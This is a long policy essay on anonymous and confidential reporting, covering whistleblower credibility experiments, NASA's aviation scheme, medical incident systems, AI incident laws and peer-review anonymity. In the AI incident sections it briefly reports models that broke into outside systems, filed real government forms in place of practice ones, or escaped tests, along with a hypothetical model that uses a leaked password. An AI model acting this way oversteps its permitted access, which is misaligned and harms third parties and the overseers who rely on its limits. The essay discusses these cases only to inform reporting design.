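The managers who substantiated these secondhand reports may have found them easier to believe, whether or not they were more accurate. In *Not just hearsay and rumor*, Stubben, Burris and colleagues (2024) ran follow-up experiments in which managers saw firsthand reports as less credible because they assumed the employee might be acting out of self-interest. The managers expected people relaying someone else's concern to pass it on only if it was legitimate. If managers therefore investigate secondhand reports more seriously, they will confirm more of them.

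This suggests that a partially anonymous reporter could gain credibility by addressing the suspicion of self-interest, with a statement such as "the decision I'm reporting didn't affect my own work or pay." Such a statement usually narrows the set of possible reporters much less than a job title does, though an investigator would need some way to check it.

Secondhand reporters may also be harder to identify. In the invented lab from the first section, 25 people worked on the model's evaluations, but many of the 200 safety researchers could have heard about a bad result over lunch, and one of them could report it and hide among the larger group. Managers who don't realise the report is secondhand might blame one of the 25, so the reporter should say they heard it from someone else, unless this would point to the colleague who told them.

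### How many reports are deliberately false?

Hotline records give no good estimate of how many reports are deliberate lies. NAVEX calls a report unsubstantiated if an investigation found it to be inaccurate, so the category includes both lies and honest mistakes. It may also include true reports that a weak investigation failed to confirm. At the median organisation, 66% of anonymous reports are unsubstantiated, but any sensible estimate of the share that are lies would be far lower. About half of named reports are also unsubstantiated, and nobody would conclude from this that half of named reporters are lying.

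Boudreau and colleagues found no clear sign that garment workers made false accusations, but those workers had little to gain from lying. A lab employee might gain more from a false anonymous report that delayed a rival team's model.

Requiring proof of employment would stop outsiders from inventing malicious reports, but it wouldn't stop a rival inside the lab. It would help if the lab recorded each report as confirmed, honestly mistaken, knowingly false or unresolved. After a few years, it could see whether malicious reports were a real problem or mainly a worry among managers. Investigators would need strong evidence before calling a report knowingly false, since managers could otherwise use the label against critics.

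### What do companies do with the reports?

Companies don't seem to take much longer to close anonymous reports than named ones. NAVEX puts the median time to close a case at 28 days, and anonymous and named cases differed by only a few days. Organisations took no action on 13.7% of the reports they substantiated, the lowest share in five years. That figure combines anonymous and named reports, and it doesn't show whether the action taken on the rest was adequate, since even retraining a manager who ignored a safety result would count as action.

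Stubben and Welch also looked for signs that internal reporting prevents later trouble, using data from more than 900 listed companies. According to *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), companies whose use of their reporting system was one standard deviation higher (a measure of the typical spread between companies) had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements over the following three years. Stubben and Welch found no evidence that heavier use led to more reports to regulators.

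They conclude that the reports help managers deal with problems early. That is plausible, since we would normally expect companies with more serious problems to have both more reports and more lawsuits. But well-run companies may encourage reporting and also get sued less for other reasons, and companies with weaker governance did use their reporting systems less. The comparison also doesn't separate anonymous reports from named ones. At most, it gives a lab's board a reason not to treat a rise in reports as bad news.

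### Do investigators believe anonymous reporters?

*Chief Audit Executives' Evaluations of Whistle-Blowing Allegations* (Guthrie, Norman and Rose, 2012) describes an experiment in which 79 heads and deputy heads of internal audit read the same allegation of financial misconduct from either an anonymous or a named source. Those given the anonymous source rated the allegation as significantly less credible.

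The researchers also varied whether the alleged wrongdoers had exploited serious weaknesses in the company's financial controls or had got around sound ones. Serious weaknesses would reflect badly on the auditors, who found those allegations less credible but devoted more resources to investigating them. So a recipient who doubts a report may still investigate it thoroughly, perhaps because ignoring it would look terrible if it proved true.

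A better-known paper with a contrary result is unusable because it was retracted in 2015. *Effects of Anonymous Whistle‐Blowing and Perceived Reputation Threats on Investigations* (Hunton and Rose, 2011) warned that audit committee members might not investigate anonymous allegations sufficiently, especially when an allegation threatened their own reputations. The journal retracted it because Hunton, who had supplied the data, gave no evidence that they were valid. His university had already found compelling evidence that he fabricated data in two other studies. His co-author Jacob Rose asked for the retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *Former accounting prof adds his 32nd retraction* (2015). Rose also worked on the experiment with the 79 auditors, but Hunton was not one of its authors.

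*The design and evaluation of an anonymous, two-way, ethics management reporting system* (Young, 2015) describes a larger experiment with 301 compliance and accounting professionals, who played an outside consultant to a fictional glass company. In the scenario, an employee had reported that the chief executive wanted to backdate invoices, which would bring forward about $2 million of revenue. Some participants saw the report from "Bob Jenkins", an accountant at the company, and others saw an anonymous version. Participants rated the report's credibility from 0 to 100 and decided how much of a $100,000 budget to spend on investigating it. Any unspent money would go towards a compliance programme that the company urgently needed.

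Anonymous reports scored an average of 72 for credibility, and named reports averaged 79. The gap of 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 10.3) is modest, at about 0.4 standard deviations. Young's figure of more than 32 points is the sum of the gaps from five versions of the experiment.

Participants budgeted almost the same amount for anonymous reports (about $60,400) as for named ones (about $60,900). The data are consistent with anonymous reports getting anything from $6,900 less to $6,000 more than named ones. One possible explanation is that participants trusted anonymous reports less but expected them to cost more to check. The amount of detail may have mattered more than the name. Participants budgeted about $6,900 more when the reporter's first message contained the whole account than when they received only half of it, although that difference could be due to chance.

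The participants made decisions about hypothetical money and had no friends at the glass company. A lab executive would have to consider a delayed release and colleagues who might be to blame. The allegation was also about accounting fraud, which all the participants knew was serious. Recipients might be less willing to believe a report of an odd test result.

### Does answering questions close the gap?

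Young also tested whether a conversation makes anonymous reporters more credible. The investigator always asked for more information, and the reporter either answered or did not reply. The table shows the average credibility scores.

| What the reporter did | Anonymous | Named | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent the full account, then went silent | 72.7 | 78.3 | −5.6 |
| Sent the full account, then replied with nothing to add | 78.5 | 77.5 | +1.0 |
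| Sent half the account, then supplied the rest | 73.8 | 81.0 | −7.2 |
| Sent half the account, then replied but added nothing | 71.9 | 76.9 | −5.0 |
| Sent half the account, then went silent | 64.7 | 80.5 | −15.8 |

The dissertation's main evidence doesn't establish its conclusion that dialogue can make anonymous reporters as credible as named ones. Anonymous reporters who supplied the rest of the account on request scored 5.6 points lower than named reporters who sent one message. This difference wasn't statistically significant, but it is nearly as large as the average gap, and the true difference could plausibly be as much as 12.6 points. *The impact of anonymous, two-way, computer-mediated communication on perceived whistleblower credibility* (Young, Courtney and colleagues, 2020) draws the same conclusion, but it appears to report the same experiment, so it shouldn't count as separate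 confirmation.

A more direct test is whether anonymity lowers reporters' credibility less when they reply. Averaged across the rows of the table, anonymity lowered credibility by about 11 points when the reporter went silent and about 4 when they replied. The 7-point difference has a confidence interval from −0.7 to 14.7, so dialogue probably helps, but the experiment was too small to be sure. Much of the pattern comes from the last row, where participants were especially doubtful about anonymous people who sent an incomplete report and then went silent, while named people who did the same lost no credibility.

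That is worrying because so few anonymous reporters return to the system. A lab could reduce the problem by asking for the most important details on the initial report form, such as which model was involved, when the event happened and where the logs are. It could also tell investigators that reporters may go silent for innocent reasons, such as losing the password to the inbox or deciding that logging in again is too dangerous.

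Even a reply that adds no information may help. Reporters who sent a full account and then explained that they had nothing more to disclose scored about the same with or without a name. This result comes from only 62 participants, but such a reply takes little effort, so reporters who can't answer a question without revealing who they are would do well to say so.

### Would a verified role make an anonymous report more credible?

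None of these experiments tested whether showing a verified fact about the speaker makes an anonymous report more credible, which is the central claim for partial anonymity. They compared named reports with unnamed ones. In Young's experiment, the allegation suggested that its author worked on the company's accounts, so participants who saw no name could still guess the role, but nobody had verified it. Soliman and colleagues' trial with junior academics had no fully anonymous group for comparison.

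The closest evidence comes from two experiments with company directors by Norman, Rose and colleagues (2021). The directors found an anonymous employee's allegation just as credible on social media as through an internal channel. An internal channel gives some assurance that the author is an employee, so this result weakly suggests that verifying an anonymous author's employment adds little credibility. But when further allegations supported the first, credibility and the resources directors allocated rose more if the allegations had come through the internal channel. One possible reason is that one person can easily write several social media posts, or posters can copy each other. If so, proof that five complaints came from five different employees might add more credibility than proof that a single complaint came from an employee.

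The evidence on dissent is even thinner. *The impact of anonymity on perceptions of source credibility* (2007) studied group discussions held through meeting software and found that anonymity may reduce a speaker's credibility and influence. Knowing the speaker's role could matter more in such discussions than in an investigation, where the recipient can check the evidence.

A lab or a regulator could test the claim fairly cheaply. Four groups of participants would read the same warning about a model, each attributed to a different source: a named researcher, someone fully anonymous, someone who says they worked on the model's evaluations, and someone whose role in those evaluations an outside body has verified. Comparing the last two groups would show whether verification adds anything to an unverified statement of the person's role. If a verified role closed half of the gap that Young found,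 each group would need about 400 people for a good chance of detecting it, which is more than Young's entire sample.

The experiment should include false warnings as well as true ones, because verifying a reporter's role might make recipients believe every report more, including a confident mistake by a real member of the evaluations team. The recipient benefits only if the extra information helps them tell good reports from bad ones, or gets them to check a true report they would otherwise have ignored.

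## What do confidential incident schemes in aviation and medicine show for AI?

People in American aviation send NASA about 100,000 signed reports of safety problems a year, often about their own mistakes. NASA removes the names and withholds the reports from the aviation regulator, which waives most penalties for people who report promptly. Medical evidence also favours confidential reports over anonymous ones, mainly because someone can phone the reporter for missing details. People can report AI incidents to several places, but none combines the NASA scheme's independence, follow-up and protection from penalties.

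### How NASA handles a report

In October 1974, an incident at United Airlines foreshadowed the crash of TWA flight 514 two months later. United had shared what it learned with only its own staff, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme in spring 1975. It soon asked NASA to receive the reports because it recognised that people would not trust a scheme run by the body that punishes them, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* by the pilots' association AOPA. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

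A report goes through six steps.

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other worker fills in a form. The top part, called the identity strip, has their name and contact details, and the rest describes what happened.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. If it describes an accident or a crime, NASA passes it to the authorities with the name attached.
3. If the report reveals an urgent hazard, NASA sends an alert, without identifying details, to an organisation that can fix it.
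4. An analyst may phone the reporter to clarify the account.
5. NASA stamps the identity strip with the date, returns it to the reporter and keeps no copy.
6. Analysts remove other identifying details, including company names, and classify the event. They add the result to a public database and destroy the original.

The report is therefore confidential at first and anonymous later, though only partially anonymous to researchers, because NASA's studies break reports down by the reporter's job.

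Several rules protect NASA's independence. NASA says analysts can't also work for the FAA or an airline. The FAA pays for much of the scheme, but NASA funds the director to assure independence and confidentiality (NASA, 2016). According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), nobody had breached the scheme's confidentiality under NASA's management.

The strip that NASA returns to reporters gives them private proof that they filed a report, and a lab's channel could do the same. Suppose a pilot accidentally strays from an assigned altitude and a controller tells the FAA. The FAA can investigate using the controller's account but not the pilot's report to NASA. It may still find that the pilot broke the rules, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence if the strip shows that they reported within ten days of the violation or of learning about it.

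This immunity applies only if the violation was accidental and did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot is unqualified. The FAA must also not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. A mechanic who deliberately falsified a maintenance record would get no immunity. The scheme is designed for honest mistakes and hazards, so it is a better model for AI incident reports than for accusations of wrongdoing.

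### What the reports have changed

By the end of 2023, NASA had received 2.07 million reports. It received 106,087 of them that year, an average of about 8,800 a month, compared with 400 a month when the scheme began.

Few reports lead to an alert. NASA's count by subject adds up to 1,556 alerts between 2014 and 2023, or about one for every 600 reports. A quarter of the alerts concerned the condition of airport facilities. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles International Airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots wouldn't mistake a closed area for a taxiway. After another, the FAA found that two charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern and arranged a correction.

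These are useful fixes, but NASA picked them as successes, so they don't show how often an alert leads to a change. NASA can't order anyone to act. It also uses the reports in research and in a monthly newsletter, whose effects are harder to trace.

*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that much of the improvement in commercial aviation safety has been attributed to shared incident databases. It gives the example of the database of the National Transportation Safety Board, whose specialist teams investigate accidents in detail. This is evidence for investigating accidents and publishing the findings, but it doesn't show how much confidential reporting contributed.

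### Why the counts don't measure danger

Monthly reports to NASA have risen 22-fold since the 1970s, but flying has not become 22 times as dangerous. The number of reports depends on how many incidents happen and what share of them people report. If 100 incidents happen and people report 20% of them, NASA receives 20 reports. If safety then improves and incidents fall to 80, but people report 50% of them, NASA receives 40.

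The number of reports also depends on the amount of flying. Reports fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded many aircraft, and had nearly returned to their 2019 level by 2023. Airlines can also forward reports from their own systems, which adds to the total without any change in safety. Immunity may distort the mix of reports, because a pilot has more reason to report a violation the FAA might discover than one nobody else noticed.

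The number of incidents a hospital records also depends on how willing its staff are to report them. *Effects on incident reporting after educating residents in patient safety* describes a hospital where junior doctors' reports rose from 19 to 44 over eight months after a training course began, most likely because the doctors became better at recognising and reporting incidents. Yet regulators in England used incident reports to assess hospitals' safety, according to *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015). A regulator that ranked AI labs by their number of reports could punish the lab whose staff were most willing to report.

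### Anonymous and confidential reports in medicine

The most useful comparison comes from a scheme modelled on NASA's. *Event Reporting to a Primary Care Patient Safety Reporting System* (Fernald, Pace and colleagues, 2004) analysed reports from 475 clinicians and staff at 33 medical practices in Colorado. Participants could report anonymously or confidentially. The anonymous form had 17 questions, including ones about the reporter's role and type of practice. On the confidential form, reporters gave little more than a name, a phone number and a brief description, and an interviewer usually called them for the rest. The system deleted contact details within ten days.

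Participants sent 708 reports in just under two years, and the researchers could classify 608. Reporters chose the confidential form for 399 of those (66%). Interviewers completed 84% of the follow-ups they attempted.

Panels of at least three people, including a doctor, then classified each event by its cause, setting, outcome and other features. They marked a feature "unknown" if the report had too little information. The last column of the table covers the 57 confidential reports whose follow-up failed, and its figures are calculated from the paper's totals.

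| | Anonymous (209) | Confidential, follow-up completed or unnecessary (342) | Confidential, follow-up failed (57) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one feature unknown | 67% | 50% | 89% |
| More than one feature unknown | 40% | 23% | 74% |
| Unclear who was involved | 27% | 11% | 37% |

Fernald and colleagues conclude that confidential reports provide better information. The last column suggests that the interview made the difference, since without it confidential reports were less complete than anonymous ones. That is unsurprising, because the confidential form asked so few questions. Having the reporter's name is useful mainly because someone can call back for an interview.

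A two-way anonymous inbox could provide some of the same benefit without requiring the reporter's name, but most people who report anonymously to company hotlines never return to the system. The Colorado interviewers had far more success phoning people, and their project paid the practice $50 for each completed interview.

Anonymous and confidential reports described events of similar seriousness, and patients had suffered clinical harm in about 10% of each. Fernald and colleagues think anonymous reports may be enough for a recipient who only wants to spot patterns that deserve a closer look.

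Doctors and other senior clinicians chose the confidential form for 55% of their reports, compared with 84% for nursing staff and 81% for office staff. Clinicians may have chosen anonymity more often because they were more often reporting their own errors and worried about being sued, or because they had no time for an interview. It isn't possible to tell from the study which explanation is right. It would be a mistake for an AI lab to assume that only junior staff need anonymity.

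People chose their own form, so the study also can't show how many would have stayed silent if only one had been available. Other evidence on the number of reports is weak. *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses* cites a hospital where reports rose by 33.6% after it introduced an anonymous and confidential electronic system, but the new software may have helped as much as the privacy. In the paper's own survey, 58.6% of nurses said that anonymous or confidential reporting would help, nearly as many as the 59.1% who chose an explicit no-blame policy. Reports rose much more, by 130%, after the training course for junior doctors, though from only 19.

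Hiding names when doctors discuss medical errors seems to have limited effects. *The Impact of Anonymity in Emergency Medicine Morbidity and Mortality Conferences* surveyed 1,002 junior doctors about meetings where staff review cases that went wrong. Those whose programmes presented cases anonymously were more likely to call the meetings non-punitive, but the survey found no other significant differences.

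Incident schemes in aviation and medicine differ on whether people can report anonymously. NASA's scheme collects reporters' names and later removes them, returning an identification strip that reporters need to claim immunity. The Colorado project copied that scheme's use of an outside body but let people withhold their names. *Development and implementation of a radiation therapy incident learning system* describes a radiotherapy scheme that refused anonymous reports, because its designers feared that offering anonymity would suggest that reporting led to punishment and would leave investigators with nobody to question. They instead promised that reports would be confidential and would not be used to punish anyone. They cited recommendations in the literature for this choice, although one of the papers they discuss, by Ford and colleagues, recommended allowing anonymous reports.

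A confidential form with an anonymous alternative seems the better choice for a lab. A third of the Colorado reports were anonymous, and even incomplete reports can reveal a pattern. The lab should encourage people to use the confidential form, but only if someone outside the company receives the names.

### Where AI incidents are reported

California's SB 53 created a state reporting system in addition to the staff channels described earlier. Developers of the most capable models must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public may also report, and Cal OES's web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal for submitting reports confidentially.

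The legal definition leaves out most near misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) explains that three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as a death after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. When an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, California officials said the incident fell below the threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

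According to CounselStack, each report under SB 53 must give the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. None of these concerns the reporter. That protects a member of the public, but without optional contact details the state can't ask an engineer what they saw. The engineer may also have less protection than they expect, because SB 53's ban on retaliation doesn't clearly cover reports to the state office that receives them.

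From 1 January 2027, the office must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary of incidents each year (California Legislature). The public therefore won't learn which models were involved, as CalMatters (2025) points out. NASA also removes company names, but it does so to encourage voluntary reports, and developers who are legally required to report don't need that encouragement.

The reports are exempt from California's public records law. However, Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) explains that the state can share them with the governor, legislators, the federal government and other state agencies. NASA, by contrast, refuses to give the FAA any reports from its aviation reporting scheme, except those about accidents and crimes.

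The EU's AI Act also places the duty to report on companies. Article 73 gives them two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death, and 15 days to report other serious incidents, including breaches of fundamental rights. Sidhu and colleagues note that the Act defines serious incidents mainly by harm that has already happened. A lab whose model escaped a test without hurting anyone would probably not have to report it under this article.

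Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. It held 657 incidents in May 2024, and a similar collection, AIAAIC, held 905, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). Editors at both review submissions before publishing them. The AI Incident Database encourages submissions by ranking contributors on a leaderboard, which suits volunteers who submit news stories but would hardly attract an insider who wants to stay anonymous.

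Outside researchers may also find a flaw in a model before it causes harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, runs a platform where researchers can report vulnerabilities in ordinary software to government agencies. Sidhu and colleagues say nothing comparable is widely used for AI near misses, and they propose a standard reporting template. They also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. This gives labs a reason to make reporting easier even if their monitoring is good.

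*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) suggests replacing free-text descriptions in standard reports with broad categories, each containing enough reports to protect privacy. Versions used to reproduce an incident or in a court case could include more detail. Using categories would protect reporters better than publishing their accounts, but investigators could easily miss a new kind of failure that doesn't fit any category.

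| Scheme | Who reports | What it keeps about the reporter |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's ASRS | Aviation workers | Name and contact details until NASA returns the strip; job afterwards |
| Colorado, confidential form | Staff at medical practices | Contact details for up to ten days; role |
| Colorado, anonymous form | Staff at medical practices | Role and type of practice |
| SB 53 incident reports | Developers and the public | The law requires no facts about the reporter |
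| EU Article 73 | Companies | The company's identity |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | Credit for contributors on a leaderboard |

### An AI incident in NASA's hands

Suppose an AI reporting scheme copied NASA's steps and received this report. On the night of 14 October, an engineer and a colleague were testing an unreleased model's hacking skills. To install an update, the engineer had switched off a filter that blocks outgoing traffic and forgotten to switch it back on. The model found a supplier's password in a log file, entered the supplier's ticketing system and opened three tickets. The engineer stopped the test after 25 minutes.

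NASA forwards reports of accidents and crimes with the reporter's name, and a person who deliberately broke into the supplier's system would probably be committing a crime. An AI scheme would need a rule, set in advance, for break-ins that a model carried out and nobody intended. Otherwise the engineer couldn't know whether reporting would expose them.

If the analysts accepted the report, they could send every lab an alert within days, advising them to check that their filters come back on after updates. They might then phone the engineer and ask why no automatic check had detected the missing filter. The engineer might explain that a manager had disabled the check because it kept raising false alarms. The original report didn't mention this, though it may be the most important fact in the case.

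The analysts would next return the identity strip, remove the identifying details and destroy the original. The table shows a plausible result.

| Original detail | Public version | What analysts lose |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer's name and number | Removed | The chance to ask another question |
| Names of the lab and model | "A large AI developer" and "an unreleased model" | Whether one lab or model keeps having the same problem |
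| Night of 14 October | "October" | A way to match the event with logs or other reports |
| Test of hacking skills, with two people present | "A safety test" | Whether more staff would have helped |
| Supplier's ticketing system, three tickets | "An outside company's system" | How serious the intrusion was |
| Filter left off after an update; automatic check disabled | Unchanged | Nothing |

The public version still contains the main lesson. But if five such reports arrived in a year, readers couldn't tell whether five labs had each made the mistake once or one lab had made it five times. Five labs would need better shared advice, while a single lab repeating the mistake would need an inspection. Giving each lab a permanent code number would reveal the repetition, but a reader who recognised one incident could then use the number to identify all that lab's other reports.

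None of this hides the engineer from the lab, which can tell from its logs that only two people ran the test. Removing names protects the engineer from the public and, if the rules are strict enough, from the regulator. Only a ban on retaliation could protect the engineer from an employer who recognises the incident.

### How far does the aviation model carry over?

Real AI incidents can be even easier to recognise. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to complete a practice version of a US government form. When the practice form failed to load, the model found the real one and submitted it, filing 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Anyone who has read about this incident would recognise it from a one-sentence description, even without Anthropic's name.

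The small number of labs makes broad categories less useful. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (November 2026) referred to "dozens" of recent incidents in which models had escaped tests and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. Suppose a scheme received 48 reports a year from six labs, divided evenly among four types of incident. A table by lab and type would have an average of two reports in each cell. Publishing only the four totals of 12 would protect reporters better, but it wouldn't help labs prevent incidents.

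Trade secrets also make incidents harder to share in AI than in aviation. Airlines share runways, charts and aircraft types, so one airline can usually learn from another's mistake without learning much about its business. An AI incident may depend on how a lab trained or tested an unreleased model. *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that fear of exposing intellectual property can lead to under-reporting. A lab may also call an embarrassing detail a trade secret, so someone outside the lab needs to see the full account before deciding what to remove.

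Immunity from a regulator would also mean less to an AI engineer than it does to a pilot. The FAA can suspend a pilot's licence, so waiving that penalty removes a serious threat to the pilot. AI engineers generally don't need a licence and are more likely to fear their employer. If a state waived fines for promptly reported incidents, the company would have a reason to report, but the waiver would do little for the engineer whose mistake caused the incident.

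European aviation law may be a better model. According to *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Regulation 376/2014 combines compulsory and voluntary reporting with mandatory de-identification and "just culture", the principle that people shouldn't be punished for honest mistakes. An AI law could similarly require labs to report near misses and forbid punishing staff who disclose them, except for deliberate or reckless acts.

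No organisation yet serves as a neutral recipient of AI incident reports, as NASA does for aviation. California's emergency office is not SB 53's main enforcer, which is a good start, but it can share reports with other agencies. The EU's AI Office is a regulator. According to Hoefer, the White House assigned a senior defence official in October 2026 to design a process for labs to report incidents to the federal government. Lab staff would have little reason to see that process as a neutral place to admit a mistake.

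*Beyond Training* (2026) argues that incident reporting in aviation works partly because airlines, regulators and accident investigators are separate institutions. It warns that without this separation, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. California's November proposals would expand incident reporting and require independent oversight of AI developers. They would also let the state order the shutdown of a dangerous model, so the body with that power would be a poor choice to receive confidential reports.

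A wider scheme would make it easier to hide individual reporters. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) calls for independent incident reporting that also covers open models and AI agents, because people had already deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026. Many businesses use similar agents, so a report that "an agent sent a payment twice" could have come from any of thousands of workplaces. The scheme could publish details of common failures and share the rarest lab incidents only with a small group of independent investigators.

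## Does anonymity make criticism more candid or only harsher?

Reviewers of scientific papers seem to recommend rejection more often when they are anonymous than when they sign their names, but they don't find more errors and are only slightly less polite. Anonymity also brings out more criticism in group discussions, but it doesn't reliably improve the group's decisions. Most of this evidence comes from scientists judging strangers' work, whereas a researcher who objects to their lab's new model is criticising their employer.

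Peer review, in which a journal or conference asks researchers to judge a paper before deciding whether to publish it, is the longest-tested form of partial anonymity. The editor knows who each reviewer is, while the author usually knows only that someone the editor considers qualified wrote the review. The review is therefore confidential to the editor and verified anonymous to the author. Three designs are common.

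| Design | Do reviewers know the author? | Does the author know the reviewers? | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-blind | Yes | No | Reviewers, from authors who resent criticism |
| Double-blind | No | No | Reviewers, and authors without a famous name |
| Signed | Usually | Yes | Authors, from careless or self-interested reviewers |

Anonymity may change what someone is willing to write in a memo opposing a model's release, and how readers judge the memo.

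### What happens when reviewers sign?

The BMJ, a British medical journal, tested signed peer review in two randomised trials. *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews* (van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues, 1999) covered 125 papers with two reviewers each. The researchers asked one reviewer to let the author know their name and kept the other anonymous. *Effect on peer review* (van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans, 2010) covered 471 papers whose reviewers all signed their reports to the author. The researchers warned about half of these reviewers that the signed report might also appear on the journal's website.

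*The academic impact of Open Science*, a review of research on open publishing, also lists a randomised trial at a psychiatry journal, in which signed reviews were significantly better than anonymous ones. The table compares the three trials, with the result for the less visible reviewers first.

| | BMJ, 1999: anonymous v named to the author | Psychiatry journal: anonymous v named to the author | BMJ, 2010: named to the author v possibly named online |
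|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of review, out of 5 | 3.06 v 3.09 | 3.14 v 3.35 | 3.36 v 3.40 |
| Recommended rejection | 48% v about 40% | 33% v 18% | 43% v 38% |
| Time spent | No significant difference | 99 v 123 minutes | 157 v 182 minutes |

In all three trials, the more visible reviewers recommended rejection less often, but the difference was statistically significant only at the psychiatry journal, where it was about 15 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 6 to 25). Quality differed little in all three, even though signing or publicity added about 25 minutes to the work in two of them.

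Reviewers who are more lenient under their own names may be holding back justified criticism or dropping unjustified criticism. To tell which, researchers would need to know which papers deserved rejection. The closest thing to such a test is a 1998 trial described in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Kevin Boudreau, 2026). Researchers planted eight errors in a paper and sent it to reviewers. The reviewers mentioned about two of the errors on average, and signing their reviews made no significant difference.

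Anonymity therefore doesn't seem to help reviewers notice problems, but it may make them more willing to recommend rejection because of the problems they notice. If the same is true at a lab, an engineer would describe a model's failed tests in much the same way whether or not the report was signed, but would be more willing to advise against release when anonymous. The lab could ask staff to sign their technical findings and give their recommendation on release anonymously.

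These comparisons cover only people who agreed to write a review, and signing puts some people off. In the 1999 trial, 35% of those asked to reveal their names declined, compared with 23% of those promised anonymity. The true difference could be anything from almost nothing to 24 percentage points. In the 2010 trial, 55% of the people invited declined, but this is weak evidence of fear of publicity, because the journal had no comparable refusal rate for ordinary invitations and people most often said they were too busy.

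Losing one person's opinion could matter much more at a lab than at a journal, because a journal can invite another reviewer, while a lab may have only one person who ran a particular test.

Senior people can be less willing than their junior colleagues to put their names to criticism or reports. *Discovery Stack Pilot* tested a new review system that let reviewers choose whether to sign, and 73% of trainees did, compared with 47% of senior scientists. Reviewers who stayed anonymous most often said they knew the authors or worried about professional repercussions. Senior clinicians in Colorado's medical reporting scheme also chose anonymity more often than their junior colleagues. Trainees may have more to gain from being noticed, and senior scientists are more likely to know the person they are criticising.

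### Are anonymous reviews ruder?

In the psychiatry trial, editors rated the tone of anonymous reviews at 4.27 out of 5 and signed ones at 4.51. The difference is statistically significant, but both scores are near the courteous end of the scale.

*Disparities in Peer Review Tone and the Role of Reviewer Anonymity* (Sahakyan and AlShebli, 2025) compared more than 80,000 reviews from two journals that let reviewers choose whether to sign. About a fifth were signed. A language model classified the sentences by tone. Signed reviews contained more appreciation, more constructive suggestions and more questions. They were slightly less critical, but that difference could be due to chance.

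Signing may therefore add kind words without removing much criticism. However, reviewers who like a paper are probably more willing to sign their reviews. The data also cover only papers the journals published, so they leave out the reviews most likely to be harsh.

### Hiding reviewers from each other

*A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other* (Rastogi, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial most relevant to a lab. It took place at the 2022 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), where three or four reviewers each judge a paper and then discuss it in an online forum. The researchers randomly divided papers and reviewers into two groups. Reviewers could see each other's names during the discussion in only one of the groups. Each paper's meta-reviewer, who oversees the discussion, saw the names in both. After withdrawals, the trial covered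 632 papers and 578 reviewers.

| | Names hidden | Names shown |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per reviewer on each paper | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Posts by senior reviewers | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Posts by junior reviewers | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Decision closest to a senior reviewer's first score | 40% | 50% |
| Decision closest to a junior reviewer's first score | 29% | 25% |
| Politeness, out of 5 | 3.73 | 3.71 |
| Papers accepted | 36% | 37% |

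Reviewers posted about 14% more when their names were hidden, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Almost all the increase came from senior reviewers, which is surprising because the usual argument for anonymity is that it helps junior people speak. Perhaps senior reviewers worried about being wrong in front of people who knew their reputations.

Hiding names also reduced senior reviewers' influence on the final decision. Because meta-reviewers knew everyone's seniority in both groups, the change probably came from reviewers deferring less to each other. Rastogi and colleagues call the extra influence "undue", but senior reviewers may have had it because they were more often right, and nobody knows which decisions were correct. The evidence is modest. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 25 if hiding names had no effect, and the researchers tested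 several other outcomes.

Politeness scores from a language model were almost identical in the two groups. This may be partly because the meta-reviewers always knew who the reviewers were. The trial therefore doesn't show how reviewers would behave if nobody knew their identities.

In a survey afterwards, reviewers whose names were hidden felt no more comfortable expressing their opinions than the others did. Their comfort rating was slightly lower, at 3.85 out of 5 compared with 4.10, though the difference could be due to chance. Respondents still weakly preferred anonymity in general. When asked what should decide the policy, they ranked reviewers' sense of safety first and politeness last.

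In *Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other in Peer Review Discussions*, Rastogi, Song and colleagues report that about 7% of respondents said they had seen dishonest behaviour that depended on reviewers knowing each other's names. For example, a reviewer might pass the names to a paper's authors, who then pressed for a good review. They also report that computer science conferences have since leaned towards anonymous discussions, partly because of these findings.

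### Anonymous meetings

While peer reviewers judge someone else's work, participants in other experiments solve a problem or make a choice as a group, using software that shows their typed comments to one another without names. Designers of these systems hoped that people would be more honest if they didn't have to worry about their boss's reaction, and that this honesty would help groups make better decisions.

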